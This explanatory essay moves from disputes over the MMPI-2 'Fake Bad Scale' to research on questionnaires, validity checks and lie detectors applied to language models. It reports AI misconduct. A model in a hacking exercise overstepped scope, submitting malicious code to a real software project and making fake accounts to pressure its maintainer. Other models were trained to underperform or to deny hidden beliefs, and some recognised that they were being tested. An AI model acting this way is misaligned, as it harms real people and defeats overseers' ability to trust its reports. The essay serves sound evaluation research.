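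Williams and colleagues see the name change as close to an admission that the scale doesn't specifically measure faking. The scale's defenders say the change addressed a concern about prejudice in court. A scale can work well under an unfair name, so the change alone doesn't show which side is right about its accuracy. But the old name did overstate what a score shows. A juror who hears that the warehouse worker scored 29 on the "Fake Bad Scale" is also being told that he faked. The new name could mislead too, since a high score on a "Symptom Validity Scale" could sound like proof that the symptoms are valid. Neither side cites an experiment on how jurors react to either name.

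In *Shea v. Long Island Railroad Company* (2009), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York considered the same words, but about the F scale, not the FBS. Andrew Shea was suing over an accident at work, and a defence psychologist concluded from his MMPI-2 results, medical records and an interview that he had exaggerated his symptoms. Shea argued that the psychologist had picked the scales that suited the defence and ignored a normal Fp score.

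The judge applied Daubert and admitted the MMPI-2 testimony because Shea's lawyer could expose any weaknesses through cross-examination and contrary evidence. He excluded the psychologist's opinion that some of Shea's problems may have begun before the accident, because the psychologist gave no reasoning for it. He also barred the defence experts from calling F the "Fake Bad" scale, because the name carried some risk of unfair prejudice and the defence had not shown that using the name had any particular value. The ruling is therefore evidence about the name and MMPI-2 testimony in general, but not about whether the FBS is reliable.

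### The scale since 2009

Later research has supported the scale for a narrower purpose than its first name implied. In the meta-analysis by Sharf and colleagues, FBS-r detected feigned brain injury well, but genuine patients with major depression or somatoform disorders also scored high on it, as the critics would have expected. In the MMPI-3 study of disability claimants, the FBS ranked fourth among the scales at detecting malingering.

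The MMPI-3 keeps the scale. A 2025 AACN workshop handout lists the FBS and FBS-r among symptom validity tests for exaggerated cognitive and physical complaints, rather than traditional psychiatric ones. Neuropsychologists have therefore generally not followed the critics' advice to avoid the scale altogether. But illness alone can raise its scores, as the critics warned, and this matters most when a psychologist uses a low cutoff or tests someone who is severely ill.

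Lawyers still contest testimony about malingering. AACN (2025) lists arguments for excluding it, including that it prejudices the jury, attacks the plaintiff's character and takes over the jury's job of judging credibility. *Defense medical exams in brain-injury cases*, a 2020 article for plaintiffs' lawyers in Advocate Magazine, questions both FBS-r and the Response Bias Scale, and still uses the old name for FBS, Fake Bad Scale.

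Some recent disputes concern the expert's methods as a whole. In *Howard v. Offshore Liftboats, LLC et al* (2016), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana held a Daubert hearing and refused to exclude or limit the testimony of Kevin Greve, one of the scale's main defenders. Accepting him as an expert witness did not amount to endorsing the FBS. The plaintiffs in *Drake v. Old Dominion* objected that a psychologist had given an opinion on a man's cognitive abilities after using only validity tests. Their objection applies to any validity scale, because such a scale can cast doubt on a person's answers but can't measure the abilities or symptoms in dispute.

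## What do human validity scales show when language models take them?

A language model is a computer program trained on a large amount of text to predict how a passage continues. Companies usually train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. To give a model a questionnaire, a researcher sends it one or more statements with a written instruction, called a prompt, to answer "true", "false" or with a number. The researcher can put all the statements in one conversation, so that the model's earlier answers are part of its input, or start a new conversation for each statement. Many prompts also assign the model a role, such as a patient or a job applicant. Both the conversation format and the role affect what a validity scale measures.

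### Early results

Speed (2023), in *Assessing the nature of large language models*, gave the MMPI-2 to GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, after asking it to pretend that it was not an AI. At item 489, about drugs and alcohol, the model stopped pretending, and she had to finish the test in a new conversation.

| Scale | T score | Usual meaning in a person |
|---|---|---|
| VRIN | 61 | No sign of random answering |
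| TRIN | 120 | Extreme habit of answering "true" |
| F | 98 | Many rare answers |
| Fp | 77 | Some answers that are rare even among psychiatric patients |
| L | 35 | Lowest possible score, no claim of unusual virtue |
| K | 30 | Lowest possible score, no defensiveness |

The TRIN score is seven standard deviations above the human average, and the model answered "true" to 77% of the statements. Speed acknowledged that this made the results questionable, but she interpreted them anyway because other scales suggested that the answers were not random. She concluded that a person with this profile would have severe psychological problems.

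A normal VRIN score doesn't make the profile valid, because VRIN doesn't detect giving the same answer regardless of the question. The L score also fits a habit of agreeing, since L counts only "false" answers. So by the rules psychologists apply to people, the model's score of 96 on the schizophrenia scale means little. Speed tried to repeat the test about six weeks later, but she stopped at item 190 because the model would no longer keep up the pretence.

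Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, found that models also present themselves too favourably. They gave eight models a 100-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). When they raised the number of items in each new conversation from one to 20, GPT-4's scores moved towards the more desirable end of every trait, by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations.

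The models apparently presented themselves more favorably when they could recognize the test. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality questionnaire from five randomly chosen statements more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking one had about the same effect as showing it five statements at once.

A habit of agreeing could produce some of this shift, because agreement looks desirable on most of the traits. Salecha and colleagues therefore reworded the questionnaire. GPT-4's scores shifted by 1.15 standard deviations when agreement always meant more of the trait, and by 0.54 when it always meant less. If the effects of agreeing and of favouring desirable answers add together, averaging the two shifts cancels out the effect of agreeing and leaves a shift of about 0.85 towards desirable answers. This estimate is rough because the reversed statements contained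 negations, which a model may process differently.

### MindShift and the MMPI-2

In *MindShift*, Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025) used the MMPI-2's validity scales on many more models. They added one of 45 trait descriptions to each of 100 short character descriptions from an existing collection. Each of the test's 15 content scales had three trait descriptions, one opposite to the trait, one weak and one strong. The strong version for depression mentions severe depression, constant brooding and suicidal thoughts. The model then had to complete a sentence about whether the character had answered "true" or "false" to a statement, with each statement in a new conversation.

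Models and people have very different average scores, so the researchers calculated T scores from the answers of 41 models. A score of 50 is therefore the average for a model playing one of these characters.

They report three results in favour of the test:

- **Fixed answering:** Falcon-7B Instruct answered "true" 96% of the time and failed TRIN, so they excluded it.
- **Random answering:** The scales' internal reliability was mostly around 0.8, much as in people. It began to fall among models with VRIN scores above 60, and the researchers considered results above 80 untrustworthy.
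- **Added traits:** In large models trained to follow instructions, a strong trait description raised the matching score in 98% to 100% of cases, and an opposite one lowered it in 95% to 97%.

They conclude that the MMPI is a valid tool for assessing personality traits in language models.

The TRIN result is convincing because a model that answers "true" to nearly all the statements is barely using their content. Falcon's other results support it. The model put the versions of a character in the right order only 55% of the time, compared with 91% for the best models. A psychologist would not interpret a person's symptom scores after such a TRIN result, but Vasiliuk and colleagues kept Falcon in their tables of scores and suggested that its high scores for fears and obsessiveness were an effect of its training.

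A weaker habit of agreeing may have affected other models' scores. The tables list nine models before and after training to follow instructions, and six of them scored higher on both L and K after training. For Qwen2.5-72B, L rose from 38 to 54 and K from 39 to 52. Training may have made the characters more virtuous and composed, or it may only have made the model answer "true" less often, which would raise both scores because "true" answers lower them. Each model's TRIN score would help decide between these explanations.

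When a prompt describes a severely depressed character and then presents a statement about sadness, it tests whether the model can work out how that character would answer. An actor given the same description could raise his depression score just as reliably, but a psychologist wouldn't conclude that the score measured his own mood. The results with added traits show that models follow roles and that the items match the descriptions, but not that a model has a personality for the MMPI to measure.

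The reliability figures have a similar limitation. The same character description comes before every statement, so the answers will correlate if the model uses that description. The link between VRIN and internal reliability is also partly built in, because both depend on how consistently a model answers related statements.

### What a contradiction means in separate conversations

Asking each statement in a new conversation changes what a contradiction means. The warehouse worker can remember how his body feels, so if he contradicts himself about being tired, he probably wasn't reading the statements. One MindShift character is a vegetarian who likes swimming and works in advertising. The description doesn't specify whether this person tires easily, so the model has to make up an answer, which it can't see in the next conversation.

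Suppose the description settles 10 of the 40 similar pairs in the invented questionnaire from earlier. On the other 30, small differences in wording decide whether the model answers "true" or "false", and either answer is equally likely. If it answers each statement in a separate conversation, it will contradict itself on about 15 pairs, well above the limit of 10, even though it processed every statement. In a single conversation, it could match each answer to its earlier ones and never contradict itself. A low VRIN score is therefore better evidence that the answers have a stable source if they come from separate conversations. A high score may only mean that the description settled too few of the answers.

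Whether a model passes also depends on the norms used to score it. Vasiliuk and colleagues took their VRIN limit, a T score of 80, from human testing, but they don't state whether they calculated the scores from human or model norms. On the invented questionnaire, careful people average about 3 contradictions with a standard deviation of 1.7, so a T score of 80 corresponds to about 8 contradictions. If a reference group of models averaged 12 with a standard deviation of 4, the same T score would correspond to 24, and a model that answered by coin toss would usually pass because it would average 20.

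### Faking for a job or a court

In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) gave seven models reasons to look good or bad. They measured Machiavellianism (a manipulative, calculating style), narcissism and psychopathy. For each trait, the models chose between possible reactions to about 1,000 everyday situations, using items that other researchers had written for language models. The score was the share of choices that expressed the trait.

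The baseline prompt contained a promise that answers were private and that no one would judge them. The other prompts described a situation but gave no instructions on how to respond.

| Condition | Situation in the prompt | Typical change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Fake good, job | Applying to work at a psychological treatment centre | Lower scores, most consistently of the four |
| Fake good, court | Evaluation of readiness for release from custody | Smaller drops and a few slight rises |
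| Fake bad, job | Applying to lead a reorganisation that will hurt employees | Higher Machiavellianism and narcissism in most models |
| Fake bad, court | Evaluation that could lead to punishment or to clinical treatment | Mixed |

Psychopathy changed less consistently, partly because many models already scored near zero and had little room to fall.

The models could have gone further in the fake-bad conditions. When Popa and colleagues told them to project a ruthless profile for the leadership job, most models' scores for Machiavellianism and narcissism rose by more than 70 percentage points. Telling them to simulate severe impairment in court had a smaller but still substantial effect. In some of these tests, especially the court version, GPT-4.1 gave no usable answer to 37% to 61% of the items, perhaps because of its safety training or a filter.

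These results show that a described situation can change a model's answers, but the change isn't always evidence of faking. A model asked about a ruthless leadership job may be answering as a typical person in that job would. In the court condition, a defendant who wants treatment instead of prison has reason to claim confusion or delusions but not to seem manipulative, so the small shifts there may mean that the questionnaire measured the wrong traits for this kind of faking. The questionnaire also had no validity scales, so the study can't show whether they would have detected the distorted answers.

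### Making desirable answers compete

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tried to make a questionnaire harder to fake. A model can make a good impression by rating itself highly on both "I finish work on time" and "I comfort people who are upset". In a forced-choice format, it has to choose the statement that describes it better. Unlike the forced-choice memory tests, this format has no correct answer, and if the statements are equally flattering, neither choice makes the model look better than the other.

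The researchers built 30 such pairs from 60 personality statements. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rated each statement's desirability on a nine-point scale, and the ratings within a pair differed by no more than 0.18 points. Nine models then played 50 characters with known Big Five profiles. Each model answered the forced-choice pairs and also rated the same 60 statements separately. It did both twice, once answering as honestly as the character could and once trying to make the best possible impression.

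The instruction to look good significantly shifted all five traits in all nine models when they rated items separately, but did so in only 4 of those 45 cases when they made forced choices. Lower precision could explain some of that difference, since 30 forced-choice comparisons provide less information than 60 ratings. But the shifts were also much smaller with forced choice, so precision isn't the whole explanation.

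The forced-choice scores matched the assigned profiles somewhat less well, though the correlation stayed at 0.50 or higher for most models. The format is therefore somewhat less accurate under honest instructions, but it reduces distortion when a model has a reason to look good. In both conditions, "honest" meant true to the assigned character, so Okada and colleagues interpret the scores as tendencies in how models respond to prompts, not as evidence of inner dispositions.

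### Models that play patients

People who feign illness and models that play patients both have to imagine what a patient would answer. *The Average Patient* (2026) compares models' answers with those of real patients. The researchers asked 17 models to answer several symptom questionnaires as a character and told them how severe the character's condition was. They compared each model only with real people who had the same total score, because otherwise a model could look different just by reporting more illness.

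The PHQ-9 asks how often a person has had each of nine depressive symptoms and scores each answer from 0 to 3. A person can score 18 by having six symptoms nearly every day and not having the other three, or by having all nine on more than half the days. Real patients show both patterns and many others, but the models strongly favoured the second. At totals from 15 to 24, the models answered "not at all" 0% to 4.5% of the time, compared with 10% to 15% for real people. Across the questionnaires, simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less than real respondents with the same totals.

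The comparison with feigners used data from another study, in which university students completed a 20-item questionnaire about post-traumatic stress. Of these, 69 had been injured, 46 were uninjured and answered honestly, and 39 were uninjured but feigned an injury to get lower tuition fees. At the same total scores, the feigners answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as the injured students, with a 95% interval of 0.75 to 1.03. Models playing an honest injured student gave that answer at most 0.37 times as often.

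A statistical classifier could distinguish 16 of the 17 models from the injured students but could not distinguish the human feigners from those students. The samples are small, and after matching on total scores, each model was compared with only 14 to 24 injured students. The failure to detect the feigners is therefore weak evidence that their answers were realistic. The gap between people and models in their use of "not at all" is much larger, but it also comes from a single group of students, who may feign differently from people with a real claim.

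The human check for over-reporting did not detect the models' unusual pattern. A person fails the check by rating three or more of six rarely endorsed items as severe. For 14 of the 17 models, no simulated patient failed, because the models reported too many symptoms at a middling level rather than too many at an extreme level. The models were playing honest patients, so these passes were not errors, but they show that a model can pass such a check while answering quite unlike a real patient.

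People sometimes report an uncommon symptom while denying a common one, but every model did this less often than people with the same PHQ-9 totals. The MMPI's inconsistency scales might also miss answers that are too orderly, because VRIN only flags answers that are too inconsistent.

When the prompt told the models to feign an injury, 15 of the 17 raised both their total score and their use of "extremely". The human feigners did not score higher than the injured students. Models may therefore be easier to catch when they exaggerate than when they play an ordinary patient. Some models didn't always carry out the instruction. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, answered as an uninjured student would in 22 of 59 attempts.

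### A model on the therapist's couch

In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and Claude to play a therapy client. Claude refused. The researchers first asked the other three models questions that therapists ask people about their early years, relationships and fears, and assured the models that they could fully trust their therapist. Then they gave the models more than 20 questionnaires, mostly about psychiatric symptoms, and asked them to answer honestly in the same role.

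The table shows scores for the extended-thinking version of ChatGPT and for Gemini 3.0 Pro when the researchers sent the questions one at a time and when they sent them all together.

| Questionnaire (range) | ChatGPT, one at a time | ChatGPT, all together | Gemini, one at a time | Gemini, all together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (0–21) | 12 | 0 | 15 | 19 |
| Worry (16–80) | 80 | 16 | 76 | 80 |
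| Obsessions and compulsions (0–72) | 24 | 0 | 65 | 53 |
| Trauma-related shame (0–72) | 3 | 1 | 72 | 66 |

When given a whole questionnaire, ChatGPT and Grok often named the test and produced answers almost free of symptoms, but Gemini did not. In conversation, Gemini described its training as an adolescence with strict parents and its safety testers as people who had betrayed its trust.

Khadangi and colleagues argue that the models' answers go beyond role-play, though they don't claim that the models suffer. Each model returned to the same few themes across many questions, the themes matched its questionnaire scores, and the models differed from one another. They also found that each model's basic account of itself stayed the same when the format of the questions changed.

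Role-play can explain all of this more simply. The researchers assigned the role, and the models had learned from text that includes memoirs of trauma and accounts of therapy. A model that stays in character should repeat the character's themes, including in its questionnaire answers. Different models may well invent different characters, as different writers would. The scores were also less stable than the stories. ChatGPT's worry score fell from the maximum to the minimum when it received the questions together, and the faster version of Gemini scored 1 for shame, instead of 72, when it answered one question at a time.

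Researchers could test the role's effect directly by giving the same models the same questionnaires without the therapy role, or with the role of a contented client. Khadangi and colleagues report no such comparison, and Claude's refusal can't replace one because it produced no scores. Until someone runs that comparison, the extreme scores are poor evidence of lasting distress in a model. Even so, a model that readily describes itself as ashamed and afraid could affect a vulnerable user who confides in it.

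### Norms made for human lives

T scores from human norms show how unusual an answer is among people, who have bodies, families and pasts. Statements about these things may have no correct answer for a model. Suppose a model answers truthfully as a program without a body, and marks "false" for both "My appetite is good" and "My appetite is poor". TRIN counts that as answering "false" regardless of content. If all 20 opposite pairs in the invented questionnaire concerned the body, the model would get the most extreme score possible, −20, by telling the truth. It could also fail L by truthfully denying that it has ever envied a friend.

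Norms from models avoid the comparison with people, but researchers have to decide whether to count each model, each character it plays or each conversation as one respondent. The 41 models behind the MindShift norms are not independent respondents, because the study found that models from the same family answer alike. If one company's models dominate the reference group, their typical answers will look normal.

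### Tests the models may have read about

A model may have seen the items, the scoring rules and advice on faking in its training text, which would make it an exceptionally well-coached examinee. ChatGPT and Grok could name the therapy questionnaires, so they had learned about at least some tests. Speed considered exposure a minor concern because many of her tests were hard to find, but that argument is weak for models trained on huge collections of text.

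Rewording the items removes only part of the problem, because a paraphrase still reveals what the test measures. Salecha and colleagues found about the same bias after they paraphrased the Big Five questionnaire, so the bias did not depend on the exact wording.

Models don't necessarily use what they know about validity checks, however. In *The Average Patient*, the researchers told some models that questionnaires contain checks for exaggeration and that they should not overstate their symptoms. These instructions reduced the number of PHQ-9 symptoms they reported by less than half a symptom on average.

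### Whose report is it?

When the warehouse worker says that his head hurts, he is describing himself, and the psychologist wants to judge whether he is being truthful. A model's answer could describe the model, a character in the prompt, or the kind of person whose writing it has learned to continue. A researcher has to decide which of these the answer is supposed to describe before calling it distorted.

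| Study | Whom the answers describe | What the researchers could compare them with |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | An imagined person who is not an AI | Human norms |
| Vasiliuk and colleagues | Characters with an added trait | The description of the trait |
| Okada and colleagues | Characters with a known personality profile | The assigned profile |
| *The Average Patient* | Patients with a stated severity | Real people with the same total score |
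| Khadangi and colleagues | The model as a therapy client | Its stories in the same role |

None of these comparisons shows whether a model describes its own behaviour accurately. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) tested that more directly. They gave 13 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values without assigning them a character. Then they had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and advise people facing moral dilemmas.

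When the researchers reworded the items, most models changed their answers no more than a comparison group of 150 people did. But when the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, Qwen 2.5 7B kept the same answer on only 19% of the sexism items. A model that picks an option by its position would behave like this, much as a careless person might always tick the left-hand box.

Jung and colleagues also found that the questionnaire scores did not predict what the models did. For sexism and racism, some correlations were strongly negative, so models that endorsed fewer prejudiced statements tended to show more bias in their letters or recommendations. With only 13 models, several from the same families, another selection might give different correlations, but this study is the closest test here of whether a model's questionnaire answers describe its own conduct.

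## Which of these designs work for questioning AI models?

Developers may ask a language model whether it is sure of an answer, whether it is pursuing a goal that nobody gave it, or whether its last reply was a lie, and they would like it to answer truthfully. The items on human tests, such as questions about appetite, are of little use here, but the designs behind them may be useful if the assumptions that make them work in people also hold for models.

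### Validity indices built for models

In *Before You Interpret the Profile*, Cacioli (2026) built six validity indices for models and matched them to scales of the MMPI-3 and the Personality Assessment Inventory. Twenty models answered 524 questions with known answers, on subjects such as learning, attention and social reasoning. Each model then chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer and whether to bet that it was correct.

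| Index | What it measures | Invalid if |
|---|---|---|
| L | Share of wrong answers the model keeps | 95% or more |
| K | Share of wrong answers the model bets on | No fixed limit |
| F | Share of answers the model withdraws on questions where at least 85% of models keep theirs | 50% or more |
| Fp | Share of correct answers the model withdraws | 50% or more |
| RBS | Fp minus the share of wrong answers the model withdraws | Above 0 |
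| TRIN | Share of the model's more common choice, keep or withdraw | No fixed limit |

Four models failed by exceeding the limit on at least one scale: DeepSeek-R1 on F, Fp and RBS; Gemini 3.1 Pro on L and RBS; Qwen 80B Think on L; and Gemma 1B on RBS. GPT-5.4 nano and Gemma 12B scored high enough for a warning, and 14 models passed.

Cacioli then checked whether each model kept its correct answers more often than its wrong ones. Among the 16 models that had not failed, the correlation between keeping an answer and being correct averaged 0.18 and was significantly positive in 14. Among the four that failed, it averaged −0.20. Cacioli concludes that the failing models' confidence carries little or no information about correctness, and that researchers should screen models in this way before interpreting their confidence. This argument applies even if models have no feelings of doubt, because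 it depends only on whether their answers are informative.

### Testing the indices

Five of the six indices depend, or nearly depend, on knowing which answers are right, and a psychologist has no answer key for the warehouse worker's headaches. Only TRIN uses neither the key nor other models' answers. A researcher who has a key can directly measure whether a model's confidence tracks its accuracy, and so hardly needs a validity scale. The indices would be more useful as an embedded check, with questions whose answers are known mixed in among questions about the model itself. That would work only if a model that is honest about arithmetic is also honest about its goals.

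Cacioli describes the correlation as independent of the indices, but it is not. For the same set of questions,

correlation = −RBS × √[a(1 − a) ÷ k(1 − k)]

where a is the share of answers that are correct and k is the share the model keeps. The square root is always positive, so a model with an RBS above zero must have a negative correlation. Three of the four failing models had an RBS above zero. The difference between the groups therefore follows largely from how Cacioli formed them.

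Cacioli also reports that two dimensions account for 94.6% of the variance in the six indices, and takes this as a sign that the structure of clinical scales carries over to models. But the indices overlap so much that they would probably produce few dimensions whatever the models did. RBS equals Fp + L − 1, and F and Fp both count withdrawn answers that are mostly correct.

To test the limits, Cacioli simulated eight ways of answering. One kept a random 80% of its answers, so its choices carried no information, yet it passed. Cacioli accepts this result because the limits are meant to catch extreme habits, and the correlation would reveal the others. But a random responder's RBS is equally likely to be above or below zero, so about half of such models would fail by chance. Gemma 1B failed only on RBS, scoring 0.028. In the simulations, random answering produced differences with a standard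 deviation of 0.070, so Gemma may be no different from the random responder that passed.

DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, withdrew 95% of its correct answers and only about 8% of its wrong ones, a correlation of −0.80 between keeping an answer and the answer being correct. Reversing its keep-or-withdraw choices would give by far the most informative confidence signal of the 20 models, explaining 64% of the variance in correctness, compared with about 3% for a model with the average passing correlation. The screen rightly classes R1's choices as invalid at face value, but they are still informative. A researcher would have to confirm the reversal on new questions before relying on it, because R1 may have misread the instruction and might read another wording correctly.

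### Paired items

Paired items depend on the test taker having a settled answer. A model may not have one, so its contradictions are informative only where its training or the prompt settles the answer.

Cacioli's TRIN does not use pairs, despite its name, and it gives a high score to an accurate model that rightly keeps 97% of its answers. The questions about keeping and betting are closer to a real pair, since a model that withdraws an answer and also bets that it is correct contradicts itself. R1 did this on 32.6% of the questions, and no other model did so on more than 0.6%. This check needs no answer key, and it identified the model with the most distorted confidence. Some details need rechecking. Cacioli writes that R1 bet on every answer, but in that case R1, which withdrew 95% of its correct answers, would have both withdrawn and bet on 95% of them, and it did so on only 37%.

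The timing of a question matters too. On some items, the models Cacioli tested also chose beforehand whether to answer, ask for a hint or decline. For 12 of the 20 models, these choices gave a different validity result from the choices made after answering. A model can therefore look reliable when it judges a finished answer but unreliable when it predicts whether it will succeed.

Researchers should also ask the two questions in separate conversations. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) questioned a model about secret goals and learned more when they began with a multiple-choice question and moved on to open ones, because the model tended to build on its first admission. A first denial could shape later answers in the same way, so agreement within one conversation is weak evidence that the answers are true. Comparing answers across conversations still can't expose a model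 that has learned to tell the same lie every time.

### Rare answers

An infrequency scale depends on knowing how genuine people answer. For models, researchers would need a reference group they know to be honest, and nobody has one.

Cacioli's F uses the other models as the reference group. If 17 of the 20 models keep a wrong answer, a model that rightly withdraws its wrong answer gets a point towards failing. F correlates 0.99 with Fp, which suggests that agreement among models could replace an answer key, but about three quarters of that correlation comes from one model, R1, which is nearly four standard deviations above average on both.

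Another approach, used to develop the original Response Bias Scale, is to test which answers distinguish liars instead of guessing in advance. In 2023, Pacchiardi and colleagues asked models 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after a statement and trained a classifier to tell from the answers whether the statement was a lie. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested this method using balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which guessing scores 50%. The method reached 85% when prompts told models to lie, but only 50% when the lying came from training, so the pattern of answers that marked the first kind of lie didn't help detect the second.

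### Uncommon virtue

The L scale of the MMPI is based on the assumption that nearly everyone has certain small faults. Models have their own faults, such as confidently stating falsehoods.

Cacioli's L counts wrong answers as faults, and researchers can verify those. That solves the problem of the devout woman, who scored high on the human scale by telling the truth. But a model may keep a wrong answer because it does not recognise the mistake, so ignorance and boasting can produce the same score. A researcher could separate the two by showing the model the same answer in a new conversation, as someone else's work, and counting only the mistakes it recognises there.

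The index also becomes unstable for accurate models. A model that gets 94% of the 524 questions right makes about 31 mistakes. It fails if it withdraws one of those answers (L = 97%) but passes if it withdraws two (L = 94%). Harder questions would make the index more stable.

Even a good version of the L scale would show only whether a model admits the faults on the list. A model can answer honestly about its arithmetic mistakes and still lie about a single hidden goal.

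### Scores below chance

The below-chance calculation applies to models as well as people, since any test taker has to recognise the right answers to avoid them. The method is more sensitive with models, because they can answer far more questions. On a 50-item test, a score has to fall to about 36% before guessing becomes an unlikely explanation. On a test of 10,000 items, 49% is low enough, because only about 2% of guessers score 4,900 or less.

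Researchers need to place the correct option first and second equally often, so that a habit of choosing by position can't produce a low score. They also need to check that the model understood what it was asked to choose, since R1's reversed confidence may come from a misunderstanding.

A model that hides only part of its ability will still score above chance. The cut scores used to detect people who do this are based on how genuine patients perform, and they have no equivalent for models. Models' abilities are uneven in different ways from people's, so a model that fails an easy task may really be unable to do it.

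Researchers can compare a model with itself instead. Cooney and colleagues trained one model to do badly on mathematics questions in English but normally in any other language. Asking it the same questions in English and French should expose the difference without any norms. But it is hard to know which condition to vary, because a model could hide its ability in all languages and show it only in some other situation.

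### Report against behaviour

Psychologists have good reason to doubt a claimant who says he can't lift a bag but plays tennis every weekend. Comparing what he says with what he does is only valid if he behaves naturally when they observe him. Researchers have an extra advantage with models because they can copy a model's situation, question it in one copy and let it carry on with its task in the other, so the question can't influence the behaviour.

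The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, did this after an incident in July 2026, when it gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network with real internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In its reasoning, the model treated the people it was targeting as simulated.

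Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed this case in a simulation for AISI, reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took the model's summary of its earlier work and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would do harm. With all 16, it still attacked in every run that continued the task. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

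Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. Just three models showed a clear gap when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

The gap shows that a model's correct answer about harm is a poor guide to its conduct, much as Jung and colleagues found with questionnaires on prejudice. It does not show that the models lied, because their answers about harm were correct and the researchers had asked about the attack, not about what the model would do next. Depending on the model, the models mentioned possible harm in their reasoning in only 11% to 57% of the runs that included an attack, so they may often have acted without considering it. Researchers could test self-report more directly by asking the model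 in one copy to predict its next action and comparing the prediction with what it does in the other.

Behaviour can also reveal something that a model denies. Cooney and colleagues trained some models to assume that the user was a woman and others to assume that the user was a man, and trained all of them to deny knowing the user's gender. One model said it had no information when asked directly, but used the feminine form when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French. On new tasks of this kind, models built on the newer of two base models showed the trained assumption in their answers or reasoning 78% of the time, compared with 60% for models built on the older one. Researchers have to suspect a particular secret before they can design such a task.

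The main weakness is that a model may recognise the test, just as a claimant who notices a camera may give up tennis. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 invented hacking scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and none for Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. We can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test.

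### Models told to lie and models trained to lie

To measure how well any of these checks works, researchers need examples of models that are lying. They usually get them by telling or training a model to lie, just as psychologists ask healthy volunteers to fake an illness. But psychologists know that the volunteers are healthy, while it is often unclear what the truthful answer would have been from the model's point of view.

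Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe three ways a label of deception can be wrong. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may have learned a reflex, without intending to mislead anyone. A model told to play a deceiver may only be playing a role. A prompt can also change what a model treats as true, so that a statement that looks like a lie is sincere. They consider remedies including reading a model's reasoning, training models to deceive and collecting cases from ordinary use. They think each helps, but none removes the need to judge what the model believes and intends.

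Cooney and colleagues tried to produce better examples. They trained 13 models, covering seven hidden behaviours, to mention the behaviour in the reasoning they write before an answer and then deny it in the answer. They removed training examples in which the reasoning didn't clearly show the belief that the answer contradicted. The table gives the balanced accuracy of four detectors. A probe is a formula that predicts from a model's internal activity whether a statement is a lie.

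| Detector | What it uses | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | Answers to 50 yes-or-no questions | 85% | 50% |
| Apollo probe | Internal activity during the statement | 85% | 52% |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Internal activity when the model answers "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
| Reasoning judge | Another model's reading of the reasoning and answer | – | 82% |

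Simulation results are therefore weak evidence about lies that come from training, just as students told to feign may differ from real claimants. The reasoning judge did best partly because Cooney and colleagues had selected the training examples by the reasoning in them, a circularity the researchers acknowledge. To include a lie, they had to show that the model believed the opposite of what it stated, so their collection contains only lies detectable in at least one way. It would miss a model that hides its belief everywhere, as a known-groups study misses skilled malingerers.

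The cut score explains part of the drop. Cooney and colleagues set it for each of the three trained detectors so that about 1% of ordinary answers would fail. Without a fixed cut score, the Apollo probe still scored a lie higher than an honest answer about 75% of the time for models trained to lie, compared with 91% for models told to lie.

### Lies and role-play

A model playing a flat-earther will deny that the Earth is round. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts this denial as a lie because it contradicts what the same model states as an ordinary assistant. An actor who speaks the same line is not lying, but the paper argues that users receive the same false information whether the model is acting or lying.

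The researchers collected 8,916 answers from three models, half from the ordinary assistant and half from 15 characters such as an astrologer and a medieval physician. Many of the eight existing probes failed to separate true statements from false ones. They did especially badly when both kinds of answer followed the same character description, which prevents a probe from succeeding merely by recognising that the prompt asks for a deceiver.

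Three further tests helped to explain the failures. Each separated truth from something that usually accompanies it: a likely answer, agreement with the character's beliefs, or obedience to instructions. In the obedience test, for example, the prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The answer "(13)" has the right sum but the wrong brackets, while "[11]" follows the bracket instruction but gives the wrong sum. Each of the eight probes failed at least one test.

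Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on simple facts, including true answers that broke an instruction, and it passed all three tests. Since they designed both the tests and the probe, other researchers need to test the probe on kinds of lies that neither was designed for.

### Comparing self-ratings with internal activity

Probes might also help where no answer key exists, such as when a researcher asks a model how it feels. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, built probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models. During 100 conversations with each model, they asked it to rate these states from 0 to 9, and they read the probes before and after the question.

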